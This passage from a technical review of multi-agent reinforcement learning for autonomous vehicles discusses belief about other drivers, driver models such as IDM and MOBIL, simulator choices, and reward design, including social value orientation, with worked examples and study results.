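How sophisticated the planner needs to be depends on how strongly drivers' traits are correlated. If everyone who drives fast also follows closely and rarely yields, a planner can infer all of a driver's traits from a few observations. In that case, a planner that used its average estimate of each driver did nearly as well as one that knew the true traits. When the traits were unrelated, planning with the full belief did much better than planning with the average, but even the best planner fell well short of one that knew the true traits.

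These gains come from favorable conditions, in which the simulated drivers followed the same formulas that the planner used to predict them and their traits never changed. When Sunberg and Kochenderfer drew drivers from a wider range of traits than the planner expected, performance dropped. A narrower range did not hurt performance, so they suggest that designers assume more variety among drivers than they expect to meet.

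One of their planners, QMDP, assumed that all uncertainty would vanish after the next step, which makes planning much faster. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) uses the same approximation to search many possible futures in parallel, and gets its belief from a program that predicts the other vehicles' paths. The drawback is that the planner places no value on gathering information, since it assumes the uncertainty will vanish whatever the AV does.

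Some traits show only when a driver has to react. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a driver model in which cautious and aggressive drivers both cruise at their preferred speed until the AV is close ahead of them. Until then, their behavior is equally likely under either type, so Bayes' rule leaves the belief about the driver's type unchanged. Once the AV is close ahead in the next lane, a cautious driver drops below the AV's speed to open a gap, and an aggressive one speeds up to close it.

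Their planner accounts for this. In a simulated ramp merge, the AV started without knowing which type the other driver was. After 0.8 seconds it sped up, which was slightly worse for it in the short term, and the other car yielded. The AV then merged ahead without braking. Such examples show that probing can emerge from planning, but not how often it helps. The method is also slow. In highway traffic, most decisions took 0.3 to 0.65 seconds, although the AV needed one every 0.2 seconds.

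An AV that probes deliberately provokes reactions from other drivers, so it must also stop at the right time. In *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026), the benefit of probing shrinks as the AV's belief becomes more certain, so it stops without a separate rule. A single reaction can also be misleading. In a lane merge from *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), the AV's belief shifted toward "aggressive" after its first probe, then toward "neutral", and then settled on "cooperative".

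### Beliefs about other vehicles' beliefs

When there are several AVs, each has its own observations and therefore its own belief. An AV can learn from another AV's actions only if it knows that AV's policy.

Suppose R is still behind the barrier, and AV 2 gives a 20 percent chance that a car is there. Then AV 1 speeds up. If AV 1's policy is to speed up 90 percent of the time when a car is on the ramp and 10 percent of the time otherwise, AV 2 should raise its belief that a car is there to 69 percent, even though it cannot see R. But suppose AV 1 has since learned to leave such adjustments to AV 2, and now speeds up equally often in both cases. Its acceleration is then no evidence of a car on the ramp, and AV 2 should keep its belief at 20 percent.

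AV 1 has a similar problem. It can safely leave the gap to AV 2 only if AV 2 believes that someone is about to merge, so AV 1 must estimate AV 2's belief. That belief depends on what AV 2 has concluded from AV 1's driving, which depends on AV 2's estimate of what AV 1 would do, and this chain has no natural end.

The designer can cut it short by fixing both policies. AV 1 could then keep a joint belief over the state and AV 2's past observations, which determine what AV 2 will do. But the number of possible histories grows quickly. With only ten possible observations per time step, there are ten billion histories after ten steps.

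Human drivers also form beliefs about AVs. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) simulates an AV that meets the same driver in 20 consecutive merges and tracks what the driver expects of it. The simulated driver becomes more cautious when the AV is hard to predict, and switches to aggressive driving when the AV has been easy to predict for several steps. In this model, the driver's belief is another hidden part of the state, like the driver's type.

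### Memory

None of the multi-AV controllers described so far computes beliefs about beliefs. The simplest alternative is a memoryless policy, which uses only the current observation. It takes little compute to train and run, and it can work well when little is hidden, but it keeps no record of R once R passes behind the barrier.

Haklidir's experiments give a rough idea of how much worse observations reduce performance, although they involve only one AV. A memoryless policy earned an average return of 137 when each nearby vehicle was hidden 10 percent of the time, and 75 when each was hidden half the time and sensor error was also higher. The return of a policy that used a short history of observations fell less, from 138 to 96. But that policy also learned from a teacher that could see the full state, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory. The 137 figure also comes from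 a single training run. And the set of hidden vehicles was redrawn at every step, so even at the worst setting, a vehicle stayed hidden for three steps in a row only one time in eight, whereas a barrier or a parked truck can hide one for much longer.

Toghi and colleagues add memory by including past maneuvers in the observation. A recurrent neural network is more flexible because it carries a list of numbers from one time step to the next and learns during training what to keep. The designer doesn't have to supply a formula for how drivers behave, but the stored numbers aren't guaranteed to represent a correct belief.

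*Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* uses a recurrent network to summarize each human driver's past behavior and predict the driver's next maneuver as a set of probabilities. It treats a prediction as less certain when the probabilities are more evenly spread, and it gives nearby drivers more weight. During training, the AV values its options as if the drivers will behave in the worst way that this uncertainty allows. These AVs completed every test episode on roads with two, three and four lanes, while two earlier methods that treated predictions as correct completed between 91 and 100 percent. A rule-based controller also completed every episode but accelerated less smoothly.

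Fan and colleagues also use a recurrent network, which takes up to three seconds of each human driver's motion as input. It correctly identified 92 percent of the drivers who were not aggressive, but only 66 percent of those who were. The predictions still helped. In a test where 65 percent of human drivers were hesitant, removing the predictions raised the share of vehicles in collisions from 0.09 to 0.34 percent and the average time to get through the intersection from 44 to 50 seconds.

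### Sharing observations by radio

Memory can't help AV 2 with a car it has never seen, but observations from AV 1 can. In Toghi and colleagues' system, AVs share their observations by radio but not their decisions, so AV 1 could fill in R's blank row in AV 2's matrix. If every AV instantly received everything the others observed, they could all compute the same belief and would no longer need to guess one another's beliefs, though they would still have to infer the human drivers' traits.

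Fan and colleagues define an AV's observation as its own current state plus the latest record it has received of every other vehicle, to allow for late and lost messages. A roadside unit watches the human-driven vehicles and broadcasts their positions and speeds. If a new message doesn't arrive, the AV keeps using the old one.

They tested this with delays of up to 180 milliseconds and with up to half of all messages lost. Completion and collision rates hardly changed. The AVs mainly took longer to cross, by one to two standard deviations of their normal crossing times. Delaying or losing the AVs' stop-or-go messages had even less effect, but removing those messages altogether reduced completed crossings from 97.5 to 90.8 percent and raised the share of vehicles in collisions from 0.10 to 1.22 percent.

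These were fairly gentle tests of the radio link. At the target speed of 50 kilometers per hour, a car travels only 2.5 meters in 180 milliseconds. Each AV also updated its decision ten times a second. If each message has an independent 50 percent chance of being lost, five in a row are lost only about 3 percent of the time, leaving the AV with data half a second old. A large vehicle that blocked the signal for two seconds would be a harder test.

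*HALight* (2026) found similar robustness in a network of traffic signals that exchange information. Losing up to half the messages, or delaying them by up to five steps, changed average travel time by less than about 0.6 seconds. But signals don't have to avoid a collision in the next second, so they can probably tolerate old information better than cars can.

Unpredictable drivers caused Fan and colleagues' AVs far more trouble than lost messages did. In ordinary heavy traffic, 0.10 percent of vehicles were in collisions. The share rose to 8.42 percent in heavy traffic where most human drivers were aggressive and some suddenly braked, accelerated or changed lanes. The AVs' predictions were out of date because they were based on motion from before these maneuvers.

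## How do human drivers enter the transition function?

Human drivers have no entry in the joint action, so the transition function, P(s′ | s, a), has to account for everything they do. It combines a rule for each driver with the physics of the vehicles. Let human driver k pick an action u_k, such as an acceleration, by a rule μ_k(u_k | s, θ_k). The rule gives the probability of each action in state s for a driver of type θ_k. (The type is already an entry in the state, but it helps to write it separately.) The physics, F(s′ | s, a, u), gives the probability of next state s′ if the AVs take joint action a and the M human drivers take actions u = (u_1, …, u_M). The AVs don't know u in advance, so P averages over it:

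$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{u} \left[\prod_{k=1}^{M} \mu_k(u_k \mid s, \theta_k)\right] F(s' \mid s, a, u)$$

The product is the probability that the drivers choose the combination u, and the sum runs over all combinations. For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum.

In the ramp scene, M = 2. Suppose R goes for the gap with probability 0.7 and otherwise eases off, while H holds speed with probability 0.9 and otherwise brakes. The four combinations then have probabilities 0.63, 0.07, 0.27 and 0.03. If the physics is deterministic, each combination leads to one next state, and these four numbers are the transition probabilities. A different joint action by the AVs would lead to four different next states with the same probabilities, because R and H choose without knowing the AVs' current choice.

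The formula has no separate term for what human drivers see. If R overlooks AV 2 in the mirror one time in ten, μ_R already includes the reckless merges that result.

### What the formula assumes

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the drivers choose independently, given the state. If a siren makes R and H brake together, the state has to include the siren. Otherwise the product underestimates the probability that both brake at once.

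The formula also holds only if each driver's rule stays the same while the AVs learn. A fixed rule can still include reactions, such as H braking every time AV 2 brakes. The rule changes if H notices over several weeks that robotaxis always give way, and starts cutting in on them. P then differs from the one the AVs trained on, and their policies may no longer suit it.

Valiente and colleagues point out that real drivers are hard to predict partly because they change their behavior in response to other vehicles. But the drivers in their simulation follow fixed formulas, so the AVs never encounter such changes.

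### A rule for following

The formula most often used for μ_k is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which computes a driver's acceleration, α:

$$\alpha = \alpha_{\max}\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{d^*}{d}\right)^2\right], \qquad d^* = d_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{\alpha_{\max}\, b}}$$

Here v is the driver's speed, v_0 the desired speed, d the gap to the car in front, α_max the driver's maximum acceleration, and b the comfortable braking rate. The desired gap d* is the sum of a minimum gap d_0, the distance covered in the time gap T, and an amount that grows with the closing speed Δv. On an empty road, the driver accelerates until v reaches v_0. Behind another car, the last term in the brackets reduces the acceleration, and the driver brakes if the gap is much too small.

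To see how an AV affects a human driver, suppose H follows AV 2 with a gap of 40 meters, and both travel at 20 meters per second. Each time step is one second. H wants to drive at 30 meters per second, with a time gap of 1.5 seconds and a minimum gap of 2 meters. H's maximum acceleration and comfortable braking are both 2 meters per second squared. At the current speed, H wants a gap of 2 + 20 × 1.5 = 32 meters and has 40, so the formula gives an acceleration of 2 × (1 − 0.198 − 0.64), or about 0.32 meters per second squared.

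| | AV 2 holds its speed | AV 2 brakes at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| H's acceleration in the first second | +0.32 m/s² | +0.32 m/s² |
| AV 2's speed after one second | 20 m/s | 18 m/s |
| H's speed after one second | 20.3 m/s | 20.3 m/s |
| Gap after one second | 39.8 m | 38.8 m |
| Gap H now wants | 34.1 m | 44.3 m |
| H's acceleration in the next second | +0.11 m/s² | −1.02 m/s² |

H speeds up in the first second whatever AV 2 does, because the rule uses the state at the start of the step. By the next step, AV 2's braking has changed the state, and H brakes too. The gap differs by only a meter, so most of the effect comes from the closing speed, which increases H's desired gap by 10 meters.

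An AV can therefore influence human drivers even though they are part of the environment in the model. Toghi and colleagues describe two AVs that slow down a human-driven car behind them so that another human driver can cross to an exit ramp.

The delay before H reacts depends on the length of the time step. *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane-Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (Mu, Zhang and Park, 2026) simulates highway traffic in steps of 0.1 seconds. Human drivers would react almost instantly with steps that short, so the paper adds a reaction delay of 0.8 seconds. The state must then include a record of the last eight steps to remain Markov.

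The IDM has no randomness of its own. For a given state and driver type, μ_k puts all its probability on one acceleration. An AV that doesn't know H's type still faces uncertainty, and a designer can add random variation to the formula. Researchers represent driver types by changing the parameters, but they don't agree on what the labels mean. This table shows two sets of parameters and what each would make H do at the start of the example, with the desired speed still at 30 meters per second:

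| Driver | Time gap | Minimum gap | Maximum acceleration | Comfortable braking | H's acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, Valiente and colleagues | 0.5 s | 1 m | 7 m/s² | 12 m/s² | +5.1 m/s² |
| Aggressive, Mu and colleagues | 1 s | 1.5 m | 2 m/s² | 3 m/s² | +1.0 m/s² |
| Conservative, Mu and colleagues | 2 s | 2.5 m | 0.8 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² | −0.3 m/s² |
| Conservative, Valiente and colleagues | 3 s | 6 m | 1 m/s² | 2 m/s² | −1.9 m/s² |

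A policy that copes with "aggressive" drivers in one paper may therefore have faced much milder drivers than a policy in another. Valiente and colleagues also give their aggressive driver a comfortable braking rate of 12 meters per second squared, which most road cars can't reach at all. They chose their values by running many settings and measuring how much speeding and sudden lane changing each produced.

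### A rule for changing lanes

The IDM only covers speed. For lane changes, both groups use MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". A driver k changes lanes if two conditions hold:

$$(\alpha'_k - \alpha_k) + p\left[(\alpha'_n - \alpha_n) + (\alpha'_o - \alpha_o)\right] > \Delta\alpha_{th} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha'_n > -b_{safe}$$

The IDM predicts each acceleration, α without the lane change and α′ with it. The label n stands for the new follower, the car that would end up behind driver k, and o for the old follower. The left condition compares the total gain with a threshold, Δα_th. The politeness factor p weights the two followers' gains and losses. The right condition rules out changes that would force the new follower to brake harder than b_safe.

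Suppose the main road has a second lane. By moving there, H would gain 0.8 meters per second squared of acceleration, the new follower would lose 0.9 and the old follower would gain 0.1. With a threshold of 0.1, a driver with p = 0 changes lanes because 0.8 is above the threshold. A driver with p = 1 stays because the gains and losses sum to zero.

R has to merge before the ramp ends. A simulator can represent the end of the ramp as a stopped car. At 20 meters per second and 60 meters from the end, a driver with H's parameters would then have to brake at about 8 meters per second squared to stay on the ramp, so the left condition is easy to meet. The merge therefore depends on whether AV 2, the new follower, would have to brake too hard.

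Valiente and colleagues set b_safe at 2, 6 and 12 meters per second squared for conservative, moderate and aggressive drivers. Suppose R and AV 2 both drive at 20 meters per second, and R predicts AV 2's braking using H's IDM parameters. To merge, a conservative R needs to be about 24 meters ahead of AV 2, a moderate R 16 meters and an aggressive R 12 meters. At 15 meters, only an aggressive R merges, but if AV 2 drops back to 20 meters, a moderate R merges too. R predicts AV 2's braking as if a human were driving AV 2, so R's decision doesn't depend on what AV 2's policy would do.

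These rules are fast and easy to interpret, but they leave out much of how people drive. Di and Shi note that each behavior needs its own hand-made model, and that a few parameters may not capture how people plan ahead. The IDM considers only the car in front, so an IDM driver on the main road would not slow down for R until R had moved into the lane. According to the 2026 survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, such rules reproduce important overall traffic patterns, but not the full variety of individual drivers or how they adapt.

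### Replayed recordings

The survey reports that widely used simulators, including SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA, still typically rely on simple rules like these or on recordings of real traffic. Recorded behavior is perfectly realistic as long as the AV does what the original car did. The nuPlan driving benchmark, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), offers both options. In one mode, all other road users repeat their recorded movements. In the other, vehicles start from their recorded positions and speeds and then follow the IDM along their lanes. Pedestrians and cyclists don't react in either mode, because their behavior is hard to model.

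In the formula, a replayed driver's rule depends on the time since the recording started and not on where the AVs are. Suppose H drove at a steady 20 meters per second in the recording, 40 meters behind the car that AV 2 now replaces. If AV 2 brakes at 2 meters per second squared for three seconds and then holds its speed, the replayed H hits it about eight seconds after AV 2 starts braking.

AVs trained on replay can also learn a merging policy that is optimal under this P but may be useless in traffic that reacts. R merges at the recorded time and place, whether or not the gap is large enough, so AV 2 can avoid a collision by keeping clear but cannot get R to merge by making room.

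### Drivers learned from data

A third option is to train a neural network on recordings of human drivers and let it drive the simulated human vehicles. The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains the network to predict what the driver did in each recorded situation. Small errors then lead the simulated car into situations that are rare or absent in the data, where its errors grow.

Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*, measured how much this matters using recordings of more than 36,000 vehicles at 11 locations, including roundabouts, merges and intersections without signals. For comparison, they also trained driver models by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to tell recorded driving from simulated driving and the driver model is rewarded when the network mistakes its driving for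 recorded driving. Because the driver model trains in the simulator, it also learns to recover from its own mistakes.

| After ten simulated seconds | Behavior cloning | Adversarial method |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in position | 14.4 m | 13.6 m |
| Vehicles that collided | 10.6% | 0.65% |
| Vehicles that left the road | 5.9% | 0.23% |

The position errors are almost the same, so measuring only those would not have revealed the difference in collisions. The adversarial method can also go wrong. At first, the simulated cars drove off the road immediately, because almost every moment of driving earned them a negative reward and leaving the road ended the run. Konstantinidis and colleagues fixed this by adding a constant to the reward.

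In this simulator, an AV can try out several plans and see how the other cars would respond to each. This requires simulated drivers that respond to the right causes, which training on recordings doesn't guarantee. In the data, H and the car in front may both have slowed for the same traffic jam. A network could learn to brake for dense traffic rather than for the car in front, and would then fail to react when AV 2 brakes on an open road. The 2026 survey warns that learned drivers can match the recordings overall and still respond implausibly when an AV does something new. Toghi and colleagues add that people tend to drive differently around AVs, so a model built from purely human traffic may not suit mixed traffic.

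Learned drivers look more like real ones than IDM drivers do. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao et al., 2025) replaced nuPlan's IDM drivers with learned ones and compared both with the recordings. The distribution of time to collision was about a quarter as far from the recorded one with learned drivers as with IDM drivers. The learned drivers' paths were nearly as varied as the recorded ones. IDM drivers never left the drivable area, while learned drivers did in 4.8 percent of cases, close to the 4.4 percent in the recordings. The figures for learned drivers come from simulations in which only the vehicles that interacted most with the AV used the learned model, while the rest replayed their recordings.

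*DriveZero* (2026) uses IDM and replayed vehicles, and also lets copies of the policy in training drive some of the other vehicles. It argues that neither IDM nor replayed vehicles respond to an AV as real drivers do. But the formula for P requires each of the other vehicles to follow a fixed rule, and a vehicle driven by a copy of the policy changes its behavior whenever the policy improves.

### A simulator as a source of samples

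Researchers rarely calculate P in full. With 18 human drivers, as in Valiente and colleagues' simulation, and five possible maneuvers each, the sum would have about 3.8 trillion terms for every state and joint action. A simulator avoids this sum by drawing one action for each driver from that driver's rule and then applying the physics to get a single next state. Over many runs, the frequency of each next state approaches its probability under P.

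Many learning methods don't need to know the transition function. Toghi and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning can improve a policy without it, through repeated interaction. The driver model can then be any program that produces an action, including a neural network whose probabilities nobody could write down.

The drawback is that samples provide little information about rare events. Fan and colleagues tested their main intersection setting in 45 episodes of 90 vehicles each, so their collision rate of 0.10 percent corresponds to about four of 4,050 vehicles. One more or one fewer two-car crash would have changed that rate by half.

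### When the drivers change

Every mix of human drivers gives a different P, so a policy trained with one mix may do badly with another. To test this, Valiente and colleagues trained AVs with aggressive, moderate, conservative or mixed human drivers, in a merging and an exiting scenario. They then ran each policy in all eight combinations of driver group and scenario, and scored it with a weight of two thirds on crashes and one third on lost travel distance.

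Policies did best in the conditions they had trained in. The worst results came from AVs that had trained with conservative drivers and then met aggressive ones. Valiente and colleagues think this is because conservative drivers yield to a merging car on their own, so the AVs learned to rely on them to do so. AVs that trained with moderate or mixed drivers adapted better, since they had met drivers who yield and drivers who don't. This agrees with Sunberg and Kochenderfer's advice to plan for more variety than one expects.

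In a milder test, Mu and colleagues trained AVs to change lanes to form groups, with all three driver profiles present. They then froze the policy and made every human driver more aggressive or calmer by 5 or 10 percent. The share of AVs in groups, the average speed, the road's capacity and the number of lane changes all changed by less than 5 percent. Mu and colleagues expect the benefit to persist under realistic variation in driving styles, but they tested only small shifts. Time gaps ranged from 1 to 2 seconds in training, and the largest shifts widened that range only to between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds.

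Fan and colleagues' tests suggest that changing the rule does more harm than changing its parameters. In moderate traffic, a mostly aggressive set of drivers raised the share of vehicles in collisions from zero to 0.36 percent. The share reached 8.42 percent in their hardest test, which combined aggressive drivers and heavy traffic with an abrupt maneuver by a human driver every 12 to 22 seconds. Heavy traffic alone did little harm, but they didn't test heavy traffic and aggressive drivers together without the maneuvers, so the maneuvers may not account for the whole increase.

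Changing the kind of driver model can also change which controller looks best. *CaRL* (2025) compares controllers for a single AV on nuPlan, which scores them out of 100. In IDM traffic, the best openly available learned controller before CaRL scored 10 points below PDM-Closed, a controller that extends the IDM. CaRL's own controller, trained by reinforcement learning, beat PDM-Closed in both IDM traffic (93.1) and replayed traffic (93.9).

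In IDM traffic, the cars around PDM-Closed follow much the same rule as it does, which gives it an advantage it would not have on a real road. When Peng and colleagues used learned drivers instead, the strengths of learned controllers were clearer. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests its controller in replayed, IDM and learned traffic, which makes it easier to tell whether a good result depends on one kind of driver.

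## What is each vehicle rewarded for?

The reward r_i determines which outcomes an AV learns to prefer. Most driving rewards sum several terms. An AV gains reward for speed or distance covered, and sometimes for completing a maneuver such as a merge. It loses reward for collisions, needless lane changes, energy use, and harsh acceleration or braking.

According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the simplest collision term subtracts a fixed amount from the reward after a crash and is zero otherwise, so a near miss scores the same as safe driving. Some designers make the penalty grow with the speed of impact. Others replace it with a continuous term based on the distance to the nearest vehicles, which penalizes risky driving before a crash happens.

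### How weights change behavior

Suppose AV 1 holds its speed in the ramp scene, and AV 2 has three options:

| AV 2's option | Distance lost | Hardest braking | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Brake late | 4 m | 3 m/s² | 1 in 10,000 |
| Slow down early | 10 m | 1 m/s² | 1 in 100,000 |

AV 2 loses one point for each meter. The designer still has to choose a weight for braking, per meter per second squared, and a penalty for a collision. The expected rewards are then as follows, with the best option in bold:

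| Braking weight | Collision penalty | Hold speed | Brake late | Slow down early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | **−1.0** | −7.1 | −11.0 |
| 1 | 20,000 | −20.0 | **−9.0** | −11.2 |
| 3 | 20,000 | −20.0 | −15.0 | **−13.2** |

At these odds, a penalty of 1,000 lowers the expected reward for holding speed by only one point, so AV 2 takes the risk. With a penalty of 20,000, AV 2 brakes, and the comfort term determines when. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* warns that small changes in weights can produce qualitatively different behavior.

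Designers often have little to guide them when choosing rewards. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) set five reward weights, between 0.01 and 20, by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight sanity checks to the rewards in 19 publications and found several common design problems.

### Separate rewards

With several AVs, the designer also has to decide whose outcomes count in each AV's reward. The simplest choice is to count only that AV's own outcomes. This suits cars from competing companies, but in the ramp scene it gives neither AV a reason to help R, except to avoid a crash.

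Selfish AVs don't always make traffic worse. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, simulated a three-lane ring road where each AV chose its own lane changes. Its reward was its speed, minus a penalty for each lane change. Across 12 combinations of traffic density and share of AVs, human drivers were at most about 1 percent slower on average than in the same traffic under a standard lane-changing rule, and AVs were at most about 4 percent slower. The road could also carry more traffic when it was fairly busy.

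The improvement came from how the vehicles sorted themselves. The simulated AVs kept one second behind each other, while human drivers kept 1.5 seconds behind any vehicle, so AVs that grouped together freed road space. Chen, Li and Zhang fitted a bargaining model to the speeds and estimated that human drivers got about 65 percent of the freed space. The result depends on the assumption that AVs follow each other closely, and they left out fully congested traffic, where their theory predicts little or no space to share.

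### Shared rewards and credit assignment

A fleet operator can instead give every AV the same reward, such as the negative of the total delay. AV 2 then has a reason to slow down for R whenever this reduces the total delay. However, an AV can't determine from the shared reward alone what its own action contributed, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

Suppose AV 1 makes room for R, which adds 4 points to the team's reward. In the same second, AV 2 brakes for no reason, which subtracts 1. Both AVs receive 3, so AV 2's needless braking appears to have helped. Over many episodes, AV 2 can still learn that such braking lowers the reward by 1 on average. But with more AVs, it is harder to pick out one car's effect, and training needs more data.

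One remedy is a difference reward, which is the team's reward minus what it would have been without the agent's contribution (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026, *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*). If AV 2 had held its speed, the team would have received 4, so AV 2's difference reward is 3 − 4 = −1. If AV 1 had made no room, the team would have received −1, so AV 1's is 3 − (−1) = 4. Each AV now gets a signal about its own action, but the designer has to work out what would have happened otherwise, usually by running the simulation again for every AV.

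Averaging rewards over neighbors, as in the on-ramp study by Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues, is a compromise. Fewer cars contribute to each AV's reward, so the AV's own effect on it is easier to detect, but the reward doesn't account for cars farther away.

### Blending the two

A designer can also mix an AV's own reward with that of others. The usual formula comes from social psychology, where researchers use an angle φ, the social value orientation (SVO), to describe how a person weighs their own gains against other people's:

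$$R_i = r_i \cos\varphi + r_{\text{others}} \sin\varphi$$

The symbol r_i now means AV i's own part of the reward, and R_i is the total the AV learns to maximize. At φ = 0° only its own part counts, at 45° both parts count equally, and at 90° only the others' part counts. A negative angle rewards the AV for making others worse off.

Suppose making room lowers AV 2's reward by 3 points, raises R's by 4, and doesn't affect anyone else's. AV 2 makes room if 4 sin φ is greater than 3 cos φ, which is true when φ is above about 37 degrees.

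This threshold depends on how the designer computes r_others. If r_others averages the rewards of 20 nearby vehicles instead of summing them, R's gain of 4 shrinks to 0.2, and AV 2 makes room only above 86 degrees. The same angle can therefore produce very different behavior in different papers. Toghi and colleagues sum the others' rewards. *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (2021) uses neighbors' rewards and adjusts φ during training to improve the performance of the whole population. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes the neighbors' part as an average and reports that this method worked better than training each agent on its own reward alone.

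*SocialDriveGen* (2025) argues that a single angle cannot distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about anyone's safety, including their own. It adds that a driver can't observe what others are trying to achieve. AV 2 can tell that H had to brake hard, but not that H is late for work. The reward in *SocialDriveGen* therefore includes other drivers' safety and comfort, but not their goals.

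Toghi and colleagues split the others' part in two, with a second angle θ:

$$R_i = r_i \cos\varphi + \left(R_i^{AV} \sin\theta + R_i^{HV} \cos\theta\right)\sin\varphi$$

R_i^AV is the reward of the other AVs, as AV i estimates it from its observations, and R_i^HV is that of the human drivers. Concern for other AVs is called cooperation, and concern for humans is called sympathy. At θ = 90° an AV counts only other AVs, and at 45° it counts both groups equally. The two are treated separately because AVs with the same policy will return a favor, while a human driver may not.

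Nearby human drivers count for more. The reward divides each driver's utility, such as their speed, by η d^ψ, where d is the distance to the AV and η and ψ are constants. A driver 20 meters away counts four times as much as one 80 meters away if ψ = 1, and 16 times as much if ψ = 2. A driver stuck far back in a queue that the AV caused would hardly count. Both social terms also include a bonus of ½ when the merging vehicle gets onto the highway.

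### Four AVs and a merging car

In 2021, Toghi and colleagues tested this reward in a simulation with four AVs and 20 human-driven cars. The human drivers followed the IDM and MOBIL, with politeness values based on experiments with people. A car on the ramp had to merge into a line of AVs and human-driven cars. No car could stop, so if the merging car failed to get in, it hit the barrier at the end of the ramp. The starting positions made the merge impossible unless several AVs helped. Toghi and colleagues trained the AVs in turn, then ran 2,000 test episodes with a wider range of starting positions than in training.

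When the AVs were selfish, or cared only about other AVs, a human driver on the ramp failed to merge in most episodes. AVs that gave equal weight to both groups did much better, but only if all of them did so:

| Altruistic AVs | Failed merges | Episodes with a crash | Average distance traveled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| All four | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

In one example, an AV slowed down to hold back the traffic behind it and moved left to open a gap, while the AVs ahead sped up. After the human driver merged, the first AV came up behind a slower car and moved back to the right. This delayed the cars behind, but on average both AVs and human drivers traveled farther than when all the AVs were selfish. Some of that gain probably came from avoiding crashes, since a crashed car travels no farther.

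Even when the merging car was itself an AV, it failed to merge in more than a third of episodes if the other AVs were selfish. A companion paper, *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021), found that concern for other AVs was enough to let an AV merge almost every time.

The large gap between 74.4 and 12.2 percent is partly due to the test's design. The scene required teamwork, so the result doesn't show how often real merges need it. The merging bonus also mattered about ten times as much as the other terms, and a selfish AV got nothing for another car's merge. So the altruistic AVs were mostly learning to earn a reward for what the test measured. The companion paper lists the hand-made bonus as a limitation, because each new kind of maneuver would need its own. Toghi and colleagues also describe their human driver model as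 conservative and limited.

They then trained AVs with many values of φ and scored each by its rates of crashes and failed merges, weighted equally. The best value was between selfish and fully altruistic. An example in the companion paper may help explain why. A strongly sympathetic AV slowed down and kept blocking the traffic behind it until the other car had merged, while a weakly sympathetic one braked briefly, then sped up and passed the merging car, which still got in. The paper also suggests that too much altruism can keep an AV from learning basic driving skills.

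### How much altruism later studies favored

Later studies with a single AV also found problems at both extremes. Poots (2024), in *RACE-SM*, simulated an AV merging among IDM drivers, half of them uncooperative during training and a quarter in the tests. The AV's own part of the reward favored high speed, but not above that of the car ahead. The others' part favored merging into the middle of a large gap, no slower than the car behind. A crash cost 20 points. Each setting had 100 test merges:

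| φ | Crashes | Merges with hard braking | Merges far from the middle of the gap | Average merging speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 9 | 19 | 21.4 m/s |
| 45° | 0 | 2 | 6 | 24.1 m/s |
| 90° | 0 | 7 | 36 | 24.7 m/s |

With so few merges, chance could explain the differences in hard braking, but not those in position. The selfish AV crashed only once but often cut in front of faster cars, which a crash count would not show. The fully altruistic AV often merged badly behind the car ahead and had to brake hard itself.

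Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Socially Responsive Autonomous Vehicles*, varied φ in steps of 15 degrees for an AV turning left at an intersection without traffic lights. In their examples, the AV forced its way through at 0 degrees. At 15 degrees it went ahead of a cautious driver and gave way to an aggressive one. At 60 degrees it waited a long time for a cautious driver in light traffic. Above 60 degrees it stopped and blocked its lane.

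Liu and colleagues also compare average rewards, which rose from 26.5 at 0 degrees to 29.4 at 15, fell to 22.3 at 30 and were back up to 29.0 at 60. These averages don't show which angle is best, because the reward formula includes φ. If the AV's own reward and the others' were both 10, the total would be 10 at 0 degrees and 14.1 at 45 degrees for the same driving. Crashes, delays and hard braking are fairer measures because they are calculated without φ.

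### Whose travel time counts?

An AV's objective can also affect drivers it never encounters, because it influences which roads the AV takes. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,200 drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör, each with three possible routes. After the drivers had settled into their habits, 377 of them switched to AVs, which learned their own routes but made no merging or lane-changing decisions. Later the human drivers could adapt too.

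The researchers gave the AVs six different objectives and ran each three times. The table shows the average change in travel time from before the AVs arrived, so a minus sign means a shorter trip:

| Objective | What each AV tries to do | AVs | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Shorten its own trip | −4.57% | +0.70% | −0.96% |
| Collaborative | Shorten its own trip and other AVs' | −4.28% | +0.71% | −0.86% |
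| Competitive | Shorten its own trip, lengthen humans' | −4.59% | +0.75% | −0.93% |
| Social | Shorten its own trip and everyone's | −4.21% | +0.66% | −0.87% |
| Altruistic | Shorten everyone's trips equally | +23.06% | −0.27% | +7.06% |
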